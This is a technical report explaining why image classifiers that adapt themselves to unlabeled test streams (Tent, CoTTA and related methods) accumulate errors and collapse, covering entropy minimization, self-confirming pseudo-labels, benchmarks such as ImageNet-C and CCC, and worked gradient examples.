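# Why classifiers that update themselves on unlabeled test data accumulate errors and collapse

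## How a classifier updates itself on test data, and what counts as collapse

Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates a machine-learning model after deployment, using the unlabeled inputs it receives. Much of the research on TTA concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A developer first trains the classifier on labeled pictures. This trained model, before any test-time update, is called the source model. The inputs that arrive afterwards, in order and usually in batches, form the test stream. Because nobody labels the stream, updates can use only the inputs and the model's own output. These updates often raise accuracy at first. On longer streams accuracy may fall again, sometimes below its starting point, and some models end up assigning every input to one of the same few classes.

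### Distribution shift

Classifiers adapt to handle distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for studying such shifts, includes one in which a classifier must decide whether a patch from a microscope slide of a lymph node contains tumor tissue. The patches are 96 pixels square and come from five hospitals. Earlier work on similar data suggests that differences in staining are the main source of variation between hospitals. Staining does not affect whether a patch contains tumor, but it changes the colors from which the network computes its features.

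In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on patches from one of these hospitals and applied it to another, where 49.6% of the patches were normal tissue. The source model predicted "normal" for 85.0% of them. This gap between how often a model predicts a class and how often the class occurs is a prediction bias.

### The update loop

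*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a procedure that many later methods build on. It uses ordinary features of a neural network classifier: its class probabilities, their entropy, and its normalization layers.

The last layer of a classifier produces one score $z_c$ for each class $c$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

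Suppose the tissue classifier gives a patch a score of 1 for normal and 0 for tumor. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the classifier predicts "normal".

Entropy measures how evenly those probabilities spread over the classes:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy for this patch is 0.58. With two classes, entropy peaks at 0.69, when the probabilities are equal, and falls to zero when one class has all the probability. Entropy minimization means updating the model so that its probabilities become more concentrated. Raising this patch's probability of being normal from 0.73 to 0.90 lowers the entropy from 0.58 to 0.33. The calculation uses no labels. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues chose this objective because, on corrupted images, low-entropy predictions were more often correct and entropy rose with the strength of the corruption.

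A normalization layer rescales the features that pass between other layers. For each feature channel, it subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, then multiplies the result by one number, the scale, and adds another, the shift. The means and variances, called the normalization statistics, come from averaging over data. The scale and shift are trainable weights. Tent changes only these weights, which are less than 1% of the model's parameters.

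One turn of the loop then runs as follows.

1. A batch of inputs arrives (64 images at a time in the ImageNet experiments).
2. The batch passes through the network. Each normalization layer computes its statistics from this batch; Tent has thrown away the statistics from training.
3. Softmax gives the class probabilities, and the system issues its predictions.
4. The program computes the entropy of those predictions, and from it the gradient: for every scale and shift, the direction of change that would lower the entropy.
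5. It moves each scale and shift a small step in that direction.
6. The next batch arrives and passes through the changed network.

The classifier outputs its predictions in step 3, before its weights change in step 5, so an update can help or harm only later batches. The normalization statistics, however, affect the current batch immediately. In Tent, the next batch's statistics replace them, while the weight updates accumulate for as long as the stream lasts.

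### Pseudo-labels, students and teachers

Other methods train the model to match a target called a pseudo-label, which is a model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. A pseudo-label can be hard (the patch counts as "normal") or soft (0.73 normal, 0.27 tumor). The usual loss is the cross-entropy between the target probabilities $q_c$ and the model's probabilities $p_c$, which is $-\sum_c q_c \log p_c$. If the targets $q_c$ are the model's own current probabilities, this expression becomes the entropy above. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats Tent as the case in which a model provides its own labels.

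Their method, CoTTA, uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student, which both begin as the source model. When a batch arrives, the teacher produces soft pseudo-labels for it. A gradient step moves the student toward those labels. The teacher's weights then shift slightly toward the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \beta\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

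This running average is called an exponential moving average (EMA), and a teacher that uses it is called an EMA teacher. The averaged weights are meant to give steadier and often more accurate predictions than the latest weights alone. CoTTA adds two safeguards. When the source model has low confidence in an image, the teacher averages its predictions over several altered copies of that image. After each update, CoTTA also resets a small random selection of the student's weights to their source values.

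The usual setting for $\beta$ is 0.999, so the student contributes a thousandth of the new teacher at every update. The source weights make up only about 37% of the average after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. With $\beta = 1$, the teacher never changes and labels every batch with the same weights. This frozen teacher is useful for testing whether a decline depends on labels from an updated model.

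### The test data

Most of the evidence comes from photographs that researchers have damaged in controlled ways. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) wrote programs for 15 kinds of corruption: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects (snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness), and four digital effects such as pixelation and lost contrast. Each has five levels of severity, for a total of 75 combinations. Applying them to the validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, produces ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C is the counterpart for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes of small pictures and 10,000 test images.

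Image corruption greatly reduces accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network of the same design gets only 18.0% right at the highest severity of corruption in ImageNet-C.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues used TTA to reduce the error at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C from 40.8% for the source model to 14.3%. Most of that gain came from recomputing the normalization statistics on the test data, which brought the error to 17.3% without changing any weights. But in the same work, adapting a classifier trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%, an early sign that TTA can make a classifier worse.

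These first tests were also short. Press and colleagues point out that the usual procedure on ImageNet-C resets the model to its source weights for each corruption and severity, so damage has no time to build up. Continual TTA removes the resets, and the model keeps updating as the data change. Its simplest test stream runs through the 15 corruptions at the highest severity one after another, which comes to about 750,000 images in the full-size version. Press and colleagues found that even this stream was too short to show whether some methods were failing. The corruptions also differ in difficulty, so accuracy varies from one to the next for reasons unrelated to the updates.

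Their replacement, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image and fades one out as the other grows, in steps of a quarter of a severity level. To keep the difficulty steady, they first measured an unadapted ResNet-50 on every combination, using more than 463 million corrupted images. They then chose sequences of combinations on which its accuracy stays near 34% for the easy runs, 17% for the medium and 2% for the hard. Each difficulty has three speeds of change and three orders of corruption, so there are 27 runs. A run contains 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates at 64 images per batch. The photographs repeat because ImageNet's validation set has only 50,000 of them, but each repeat has a new random crop and usually a different corruption.

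An easier way to get a long stream is to repeat a short one. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, motivate this with a surveillance camera that goes through the same changes of light every day. They run through the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C 20 times, 3 million images in total, and compare the error on each pass with the error on earlier ones. Because the images are the same each time, harder inputs cannot explain a rising error. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use a harsher variant, with 20 passes through only the four ImageNet-C corruptions on which the source model is less than 10% accurate.

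The order of the classes also matters. In a class-correlated stream, inputs of the same class arrive close together, so a batch may contain only a few classes even if all are equally common over the whole stream. Hoang and colleagues use this ordering in their repeated streams.

### Error accumulation, forgetting and collapse

Writers on the subject often use these three terms together, and a model in trouble may show all three. They name different things.

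Error accumulation is a decline over successive updates in which earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. A drop in accuracy is not enough to establish it, because the stream may have become harder. CCC and the repeated streams are designed largely to rule that out. Even a steady decline at constant difficulty does not show that earlier mistakes caused later ones. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, track the negative flip rate, the share of inputs that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model does not. A rising rate shows that damage is building up, but showing that wrong pseudo-labels cause it requires changing the source of the labels and checking whether the rate still rises.

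Forgetting is the loss, during adaptation, of abilities or features that the source model had. The direct test is to measure the adapted model's error on source data. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) reports this test on a long ImageNet-C stream with 50,000 images per corruption. CoTTA's error on source data rose steadily over the stream. Yet on a similar stream, Press and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 34.0% for CoTTA, against 18.0% for the source model. A model can therefore keep getting worse on source data and still be worth using on the new data.

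Two definitions of collapse are in use. According to Hoang and colleagues, a model has collapsed if some set of classes still occurs in the stream with positive probability, but the probability that the model predicts any of them has gone to zero. They regard this state as irrecoverable unless someone resets all the weights to their source values. Lim and colleagues describe the extreme form, in which the model predicts only a few classes for all inputs.

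Sójka and colleagues define a collapsed model as one that is less accurate than the source model. Press and colleagues had already used the term this way in 2023.

A made-up example shows how far the two can diverge. It compares a source model and two adapted models on a stream of 100 cat, 100 dog and 100 ship images. Each cell gives the number of images that the model labels cat, dog and ship, in that order.

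| True class | Source model | Adapted model that drops ships | Adapted model that confuses all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50, 25, 25 | 90, 10, 0 | 40, 30, 30 |
| Dog | 25, 50, 25 | 10, 90, 0 | 30, 40, 30 |
| Ship | 25, 25, 50 | 50, 50, 0 | 30, 30, 40 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| Collapse by missing classes? | – | yes | no |
| Collapse by accuracy? | – | no | yes |

The model that never predicts "ship" scores ten points higher than the source model because it is much better at classifying cats and dogs. The other model predicts every class exactly as often as it occurs but still performs worse than the source model.

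Accuracy can also understate collapse on real data. In the hospital example, Nielen and colleagues applied entropy minimization, and the share of patches that the model called normal rose from 85.0% to 100.0%, so it no longer detected any tumors. Its accuracy was then 49.6%, the share of patches that really were normal. The source model had called 15.0% of patches tumor, so even if all of those calls were right, its accuracy was only 64.6%. A change that makes the classifier medically worthless therefore lowers its accuracy by at most 15 points, and would not have lowered it at all if half of the tumor calls had been false alarms.

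Press and colleagues report an opposite case. They ran EATA, an entropy-minimization method that skips uncertain inputs and penalizes departures from the source weights, on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. On the medium CCC runs, it averaged 38.5% accuracy, against 42.0% for the source model. This is collapse by the accuracy definition, but a model that predicted only a handful of ImageNet's 1,000 classes could not get close to 38.5%. The accuracy definition also depends on how good the source model was. On the hard CCC runs, the source model is right about 2% of the time, so an adapted model's accuracy can hardly fall below it.

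From here on, this report uses "collapse" on its own in Hoang and colleagues' sense, which is the more specific of the two. For the other sense, it uses "accuracy below the source model's."

### Five explanations and where they part

Researchers have offered five main explanations for the decline:

- Wrong pseudo-labels confirm themselves, because a model trained on its own mistake is more likely to repeat it on the next batch, as Wang, Fink and colleagues argue.
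- The entropy objective is at fault, since a model that gives one confident answer to every input has minimal entropy.
- The shift biases the predictions toward certain classes before any update, and entropy minimization then enlarges the bias; this is the view of Nielen and colleagues and, for models that combine images with text, of *CAMA* (2026).
- Normalization statistics follow whatever the recent batches contain, so an unrepresentative batch distorts the features of every input in it.
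- The updates wear away features that the source model learned from labeled data, and with them the means of telling some classes apart.

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same model, but they differ on whether the decline requires feedback, in which the updated model supplies its own later targets. If self-confirming labels are the cause, taking targets from a frozen teacher should stop the decline. If the decline can come from a bias due to the shift alone, or from a loss of features that any long run of updates would cause, freezing the teacher might only slow it. Sójka and colleagues tested the effect of freezing the teacher.

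They also differ on whether collapse is caused by the length of the stream, the size of each update, the order of the classes or the severity of the shift. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), a study on CIFAR-10-C, found no evidence of collapse in Tent or EATA at the stream length it tested. Hoang and colleagues found that the error of another method, RoTTA, rose above the source model's during 20 passes over the same benchmark. Stream length is an obvious possible explanation, but the studies also differ in method and class order.

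Resetting a model periodically is a simple way to avoid collapse. Press and colleagues return the model to its source weights every 1,000 updates, which limits how much damage can build up but also discards whatever the model had gained. It is much less clear whether a model can keep adapting indefinitely without resets, or whether on some streams any rule that learns from its own predictions must eventually lose classes.

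## Wrong pseudo-labels that confirm themselves

The oldest of the five explanations is that wrong pseudo-labels cause the decline. When a model trains on a wrong label, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake on that input and similar ones, so the next batch gets more wrong pseudo-labels, with higher confidence. Nothing in the loop can reveal the error, because the training loss falls whether the model moves toward a wrong label or a right one. Researchers call this confirmation bias. In its strongest form, the explanation is that wrong pseudo-labels are enough on their own. The model would still decline, only more slowly, even if the classes were equally common, the normalization statistics were sound and the steps were small.

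### From a self-taught detector to changing test streams

Training a machine on its own output is much older than TTA. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analyzed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern appearing at random in noise. If a teacher supplies the right answers, the machine converges to the optimal detector. If the machine learns from its own output instead, it does not converge to the optimal detector, but according to the analysis it performs almost as well in any practical case.

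Later self-training methods continued to use some true labels. The survey *Self-Training* (2022) describes the basic algorithm, in which a classifier learns from a labeled set and then assigns pseudo-labels to part of the unlabeled data. A new classifier learns from the labeled and pseudo-labeled data together, and the cycle repeats until no unlabeled data remain. Because every round includes the labeled examples, they continue to counteract errors in the pseudo-labels.

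Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured what happens when that pull is weak. They trained a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10 with true labels for only 4,000 or 500 of its images. After a warm-up on the labeled images, the network's own softmax outputs served as soft labels for the rest, updated at the end of every epoch (one pass through the data). Error on held-out images was 11.4% with 4,000 true labels and 52.4% with 500. A network trained on 500 labeled images alone had an error of 43.6%, so adding more than 40,000 images with self-made labels seems to have increased the error. The comparison is rough because the two runs differed in augmentation, dropout and evaluation images.

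They also tracked how certain the network was about the images it got wrong by averaging $-\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log p_c$ over those images, where $C$ is the number of classes and $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. This average is lowest when the probabilities are equal and grows as the probability concentrates on one class. It rose sharply during plain pseudo-labeling, which means the network became more certain of its mistakes.

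Two changes reduced the error. The first was mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. The second was to include 16 labeled images in every batch of 100, where random sampling would include about one. With 500 labels, mixup alone cut the error to 32.1%, the extra labeled images alone cut it to 35.1%, and both together cut it to 13.7%. The second change can't be used on a test stream, which has no labeled images.

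The plain version had 52.4% error even though it already included a guard against collapse, a penalty for assigning all images to one class. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that extra pseudo-labels from another source help more when they are added early in training, because the model's own labels are usually worst then. A source model is in a similar position when the test data has just shifted.

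Wang, Fink and colleagues applied the argument to test streams that change over time. As the data keep shifting, they argue, pseudo-labels become noisier and their confidence less reliable, which makes error accumulation more likely. After a hard stretch, the model may also fail to recover when milder data return. They ran several methods through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, without resets. The table gives the error in percent.

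| Method | First corruption (Gaussian noise) | Last corruption (JPEG compression) | Mean of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 73.0 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| New normalization statistics only | 42.1 | 41.2 | 35.4 |
| Hard pseudo-labels | 38.1 | 64.5 | 46.2 |
| Tent | 37.2 | 90.4 | 60.9 |
| CoTTA | 40.1 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

The second row is a control. Its weights never change, and its error is about the same on the last corruption as on the first, so harder images cannot explain the rise in the next two rows. Both methods that learn from their own unaveraged predictions start with lower error than the control and end with much higher error. Tent's error rises much more steeply than that of hard pseudo-labeling on the same stream, which suggests that the loss function matters as well as the labels.

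The same pattern appeared in a different task. The researchers took a network that assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class and adapted it to images of fog, night, rain and snow, repeating the sequence ten times. They scored it by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Tent's score on the night images fell from 40.2% in the first round to 29.8% in the tenth, while CoTTA's went from 41.2% to 41.0%.

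CoTTA tries to break this cycle by averaging predictions so that fewer pseudo-labels are wrong. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's mean error over the stream was 20.7%. Using an EMA teacher lowered it to 18.3%, then averaging the teacher's predictions over altered copies of uncertain images lowered it to 17.4%, and randomly resetting individual weights lowered it to 16.2%. The first drop can't be attributed to the labels alone, because CoTTA also trains every weight, while Tent trains only the normalization scale and shift. The 0.9-point drop to 17.4% is cleaner evidence, because only the labels changed. The resets don't change the labeling rule, so their gain is as consistent with less forgetting as with less confirmation bias.

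Performance still declined with better labels. With both kinds of averaging but no resets, the error on low-contrast images, which come late in the stream, was 13.6%, compared with 12.1% for a version of Tent that returned to the source model before each corruption. Wang, Fink and colleagues conclude that errors accumulate because some wrong predictions are inevitable.

### How a label changes the scores

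The cross-entropy loss shows why a wrong label reinforces itself. Substituting the softmax formula for $p_c$ into $-\sum_c q_c \log p_c$, and using the fact that the targets $q_c$ add up to one, gives

$$L = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_c q_c z_c$$

With the targets held fixed, the derivative with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - q_c$$

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a step of size $\eta$ taken directly on the scores changes $z_c$ by $\eta\,(q_c - p_c)$. For a hard pseudo-label $k$, the target is 1 for class $k$ and 0 for the others. Whatever the true class is, the score of $k$ rises by $\eta\,(1 - p_k)$ and the score of every other class $c$ falls by $\eta\,p_c$.

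Suppose an input belongs to class B, but a two-class model gives class A a probability of 0.6. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, $d = z_A - z_B$, through $p_A = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, so $d$ starts at 0.41. The pseudo-label is A, and the push on $d$ is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. One step of size 1 raises $d$ to 0.81 and the probability of A to about 0.69. Two more steps on the same input would raise the probability to about 0.80. With the true label, the push would have been $-0.6$, and one step would have lowered the probability of A to 0.45, enough to correct the prediction.

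Soft labels weaken the effect. If the target is the student's own output and stays fixed during the step, then $q_c - p_c$ is zero for every class and the model doesn't change. An update requires a gap between target and output. Rounding to a hard label creates one, as does using a teacher with different weights or a different view of the image. Entropy minimization creates one by letting the soft target change with the output, as the next section explains.

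In Arazo and colleagues' experiment the same images came back every epoch, so a wrong label could confirm itself on the very image that had produced it. A test stream may never show an image twice. There the mistake has to travel through the weights. In the last layer of a network, the score of class $c$ is usually $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $h$ is the list of features that the earlier layers computed for the input, $w_c$ holds the weights for that class and $b_c$ is a constant called the bias. If both are trainable, a step changes $w_c$ by $\eta\,(q_c - p_c)\,h$ and $b_c$ by $\eta\,(q_c - p_c)$. For a later input with features $h'$, the score of class $c$ therefore changes by

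$$\eta\,(q_c - p_c)\,(h \cdot h' + 1)$$

The product $h \cdot h'$ is large when the two inputs have similar features. If the model labels a dog in fog "cat", training on that label therefore raises the cat score mainly for other animals in fog, while the added 1, which comes from the bias, raises it for every input. The algebra is longer for the normalization weights that Tent trains, but all inputs share those weights too.

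### Why shared errors add up

Now take a batch of ten inputs. The model predicts A for seven of them and B for three, each with probability 0.6. Consider a shift $b$ that adds the same amount to $d$ for all ten, as a change in the biases would. Each input with pseudo-label A pushes $b$ up by 0.4, and each with pseudo-label B pushes it down by 0.4. The net push is

$$7 \times 0.4 - 3 \times 0.4 = 1.6$$

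toward A, whatever the true labels are.

If a batch of ten contains five examples of each class, and the model gives A a probability of 0.6 on seven examples and 0.4 on the other three, its probabilities for A add up to $7 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.4 = 5.4$. This is 0.4 above the true count. Training on the true labels would lower the total toward 5, but training on pseudo-labels raises it toward 7, the number of examples the model labels A. Hard labels turn a small excess of A in the probabilities into a larger one, and the update then moves the probabilities toward those labels.

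Suppose the same ten inputs keep arriving and each step moves $b$ by the average push per input. The first step moves it by 0.16. As $b$ rises, the three inputs with pseudo-label B move closer to the boundary, and after the fourth step the model predicts A for all ten, even though only $b$ has changed. From then on, every pseudo-label pushes toward A.

Wrong labels do less harm when their errors point in different directions, because they mostly cancel. If 100 wrong labels each push a shared parameter by 0.4 toward A, the total is 40. If the direction of each push is instead random and independent of the others, a typical total is only $0.4 \times \sqrt{100} = 4$. Correct labels push consistently toward separating the classes, so they can easily outweigh this remainder.

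Distribution shift tends to produce shared errors because one cause affects many inputs at once. A different stain, for example, changes the color of every patch from a hospital. If shared errors drive the decline, predictions should crowd into fewer classes as accuracy falls, and two studies from 2026 found this. Lim and colleagues measured how concentrated the average prediction of each batch was on the hard CCC runs, and report a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) tracked the effective number of classes among a teacher's pseudo-labels on ImageNet-C and found that it shrank as the error grew. The correlation does not show which came first, because a bias that the shift creates before any update would lead to the same crowding.

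### What a confidence filter lets through

A common remedy is to train only on predictions whose probability exceeds a threshold. This removes the predictions that are most often wrong. It also removes the largest pushes, since a prediction at 0.6 pushes $d$ by 0.4 and one at 0.95 by only 0.05. However, *FogTTA* (2026), which adapts an object detector to fog, notes that a higher threshold makes the remaining labels more precise but discards more correct ones.

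Confidence filters can fail because the same model produces both the answer and the confidence, and the shift distorts both. A threshold of 0.9 doesn't remove a wrong answer that the model gives with 0.95 confidence. In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model that answers questions about texts while the kind of text keeps changing. A plain confidence filter did worse than no filter, which they attribute to overconfident wrong predictions under the shift. Selection can still help as one part of a method. In the same study, Tent lowered the average share of exactly correct answers from 54.2% for the source model to 26.8%. SAR, which selects inputs by entropy and also changes the optimizer, averaged 52.1%, so it avoided most of the damage but didn't improve on the source model.

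Filtering also changes which classes supply the updates. Suppose the model predicts A for seven inputs with confidence 0.95 and B for three with confidence 0.8. Without a filter, the net push on the shared shift is $7 \times 0.05 - 3 \times 0.2 = -0.25$, toward B. A threshold at 0.9 removes all three B's, and the push becomes 0.35 toward A. The filter reverses the update even if all ten predictions are correct. *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts* (2025) observes that shifts consistently affect some classes more than others, and argues that methods that treat all classes equally let errors accumulate. If the model also becomes less confident on the more affected classes, a single threshold will drop those classes first.

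Few studies report how accurate the accepted labels are as adaptation goes on. *HSTTA* (2026) does, for a system that uses recordings of brain activity to identify which of 200 pictures a person was looking at. PASLE, one of the methods it tests, gives a recording a single picture as its pseudo-label when the prediction is confident enough. Over repeated passes through the same recordings, the number of these labels grew from 72 to 185 while their accuracy fell. This is the pattern expected from confirmation bias, in which the model also becomes more confident in wrong predictions.

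Part of the fall could occur because the easiest recordings qualify first and harder ones join later, which would lower the average even if no mistake led to another. In the same study, *HSTTA*'s own method also accepted more single-picture labels over time, from 41 to 129, but they stayed accurate. It keeps such a label only if a search in the opposite direction, from the picture to the recordings, finds the same pair. When the researchers removed this check, accuracy declined in the later passes. This suggests that growth in the number of labels is not enough to explain the fall. Although PASLE's labels got worse on average, it still raised the share of correct matches from 25.7% for the unadapted system to 49.4%.

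*When Normality Shifts* (2026), which adapts anomaly detectors for tabular data, tracked the accuracy of confident pseudo-labels on four data sets. Accuracy fluctuated instead of falling steadily, and the paper concludes that label noise does not cause lasting degradation. However, the measurements cover only the early iterations, and the declines in CoTTA's experiments were worst toward the end of the stream.

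### The objection from noisy labels

Neural networks often learn well from data with many wrong labels, so it is not obvious why wrong pseudo-labels should be ruinous. If someone randomly replaces 40% of the labels in a ten-class problem, spreading them evenly over the other nine classes, the average target for a dog image is 0.6 for "dog" and about 0.04 for each other class. On average, training still favors the right answer by a wide margin. Pseudo-labeling also often succeeds. With 4,000 true labels, Arazo and colleagues' plain version had an error of 11.4%, against 19.3% for a network trained on labeled images alone, though the runs differed in the same ways as before.

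A network's mistakes depend on the features of the input, so random replacement is the wrong model of the noise. If fog makes a certain kind of dog look like a cat to the network, nearly all such dogs are labeled "cat", and the average target for them is wrong. More data will not help, because new dogs of that kind will be mislabeled too. The noise also changes during training. In an ordinary noisy data set, the wrong labels stay fixed, but a model that learns to classify foggy dogs as cats will mislabel more of them in the next batch.

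A method could pass a common robustness test, in which pseudo-labels are flipped at random, and still fail on mistakes that many inputs share. Random flips are independent of the model, so they are the errors most likely to cancel out. *SloMo-Fast* (2025), for example, flips up to 40% of its teacher's pseudo-labels at random and reports that its accuracy declines more slowly than that of CoTTA or Tent under the same treatment.

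Amar and Lindenbaum's experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the shared part of the labels directly. Their procedure, SCALAR, keeps the teacher's most recent predictions (1,024 on ImageNet-C) and rescales them so that every class receives roughly the same total probability. The student then learns partly from the rescaled labels. They tried it on a stream where, within each corruption, 50 of the 1,000 classes supply about 84% of the images. Although equal shares are badly wrong for this stream, SCALAR reduced the average error with fast updates from 86.8% to 48.1%. Using the true class shares instead lowered the error by only two more percentage points. SCALAR also reduced the decline of EATA, even though EATA already skips uncertain inputs.

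So labels with the wrong class proportions can keep a model stable when its own labels do not. This evidence suggests that the shared push toward a few classes accumulates, more than label error itself. With slow updates, the unmodified version was already stable from run to run, and giving each class an equal share of the labels raised the error from 47.5% to 49.1%.

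## An entropy objective whose minimum ignores the input

A tissue classifier that calls every patch "normal" with full confidence has zero entropy, the lowest possible value of the loss that Tent minimizes. Some researchers think this is the root cause of the decline. In their view, a model can fail even without unlucky labels or a skewed stream, because gradient descent keeps lowering the loss until the model's predictions no longer depend on the input.

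Any loss that scores each prediction separately shares this weakness with entropy, because the output that scores best for one input scores best for all of them. For example, the cross-entropy on hard pseudo-labels is also zero when a model confidently labels everything "normal". Skipping some inputs doesn't help, because a constant answer still minimizes the loss on the rest. To rule out a constant answer, a loss has to compare predictions with each other or with something outside the updated model.

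### Tent's safeguard

When Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced Tent, they noted that optimizing a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the most likely class. To guard against this, Tent lowers the entropy of a whole batch by adjusting weights that all its inputs share. It can't set each prediction separately, so a change that makes one prediction more confident may make another less confident.

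How well entropy minimization works depends on which weights it updates. Raising one bias in the last layer far enough would send every input to the same class. Tent does not update that layer. Training only the last layer with the same loss could improve results at first, but further updates made them worse. Training all the weights never improved on the source model. On VisDA-C, where a model trained on rendered 3D objects has to recognize real ones, training everything except the last layer cut the error to 39.6%, compared with 45.6% for ordinary Tent and 56.1% for the source model.

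They also compared the change in entropy with the change in true loss, the cross-entropy computed from the real labels. Both fell for most of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22, so the size of the drop in entropy was a poor guide to how much the model had improved.

### How the entropy gradient moves a prediction

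Differentiating the entropy $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$ with respect to the score $z_k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_c (\log p_c + 1)\,\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k}$$

The 1 drops out because the probabilities always add up to one. Softmax gives $\partial p_c/\partial z_k = p_k(1-p_k)$ for $c = k$ and $-p_c\,p_k$ for every other class. Substituting these leaves

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

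Descent therefore raises the score of class $k$ if $p_k$ is greater than $e^{-H}$ and lowers it if $p_k$ is smaller. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this threshold is 0.36, so only the first class's score rises. With 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the threshold is 0.39, so the first two scores rise and the third falls, whereas a hard pseudo-label would raise only one score.

The formula also shows how a model can learn from a soft label identical to its own output. If the label were held fixed, the gradient would be zero, so the whole gradient above comes from the label changing along with the scores. Entropy minimization therefore trains the model on soft labels that change with it, and each step makes the next label more concentrated.

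With two classes, everything depends on the difference $d = z_A - z_B$. Writing $p$ for the probability of A, $\log p + H$ equals $(1-p)\,d$, and a step of size $\eta$ on $d$ changes it by

$$\eta\, d\, p\,(1-p)$$

The table compares this push, for a step of size 1, with the push of $1-p$ from a hard pseudo-label.

| Probability of the predicted class | Push from entropy | Push from a hard pseudo-label |
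|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

When both classes have probability 0.5, neither leads, and the gradient of entropy with respect to the scores is zero. The gradient is also small when the leading class's probability $p$ is near 1, because the softmax is so flat there that changing the scores hardly changes the probabilities. The gradient is largest at a probability of about 0.82, where $d\,(2p-1) = 1$ and $d$ is the difference between the two scores. Minimizing entropy changes the scores less than training on hard labels does when $p$ is below about 0.78, and more when it is above.

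Sharing weights across a batch doesn't always prevent the trivial solution. In the earlier batch of ten, with seven predictions of A and three of B at 0.6, and only the shared shift $b$ changing, entropy minimization makes the model predict A for all ten after seven steps, compared with four for hard pseudo-labels.

Minimizing entropy can also worsen an imbalance that hard labels would correct. Suppose the model predicts A for five inputs and B for five, again at 0.6, and $b$ has drifted by 0.1 toward A. The A predictions are now slightly more confident than the B predictions. Below the peak, entropy pushes more confident predictions harder, so the average push is 0.022 further toward A. Hard labels push less confident predictions harder, so their average push is 0.024 back toward B. If the predictions had started at 0.9, beyond the peak, entropy would also have pushed back toward B, by 0.007.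 In this small model, minimizing entropy therefore moves the classifier further toward one class when its predictions are uncertain, but back toward balance when they are confident.

### Inflated scores and a dominant class

*ZeroSiam* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes two shortcuts that lower entropy without helping the model recognize the input better. One is to inflate the scores. Doubling the tissue patch's scores of 1 and 0 lowers its entropy from 0.58 to 0.37, and multiplying them by five lowers it to 0.04. The prediction stays the same, so inflation alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but the confidence is no longer a good guide to whether the prediction is correct. The other shortcut is to move the scores of all inputs toward one dominant class, which makes other classes disappear from the predictions.

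They looked for both while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to the snow images of ImageNet-C at the highest severity. This network uses group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image, so an unrepresentative batch could not distort them. The length of the score vector grew rapidly. The average score vector also grew relative to the individual ones, which means different images were getting increasingly similar scores.

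Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, doubt that inflation matters in most TTA, because the last layer usually stays fixed. But the scales that Tent trains can enlarge the features, and larger features produce larger scores even when the last layer is fixed. The growth that Chen and colleagues measured suggests that this happens, at least in their network.

To prevent collapse, ZeroSiam adds a small trainable layer just before the classifier. It computes two predictions from the same features, the first with this layer and the second without. It minimizes the entropy of the first prediction and penalizes that prediction's distance from the second, which it treats as a fixed target. In the snow test, the score vectors grew slowly and then leveled off, and one direction became less dominant.

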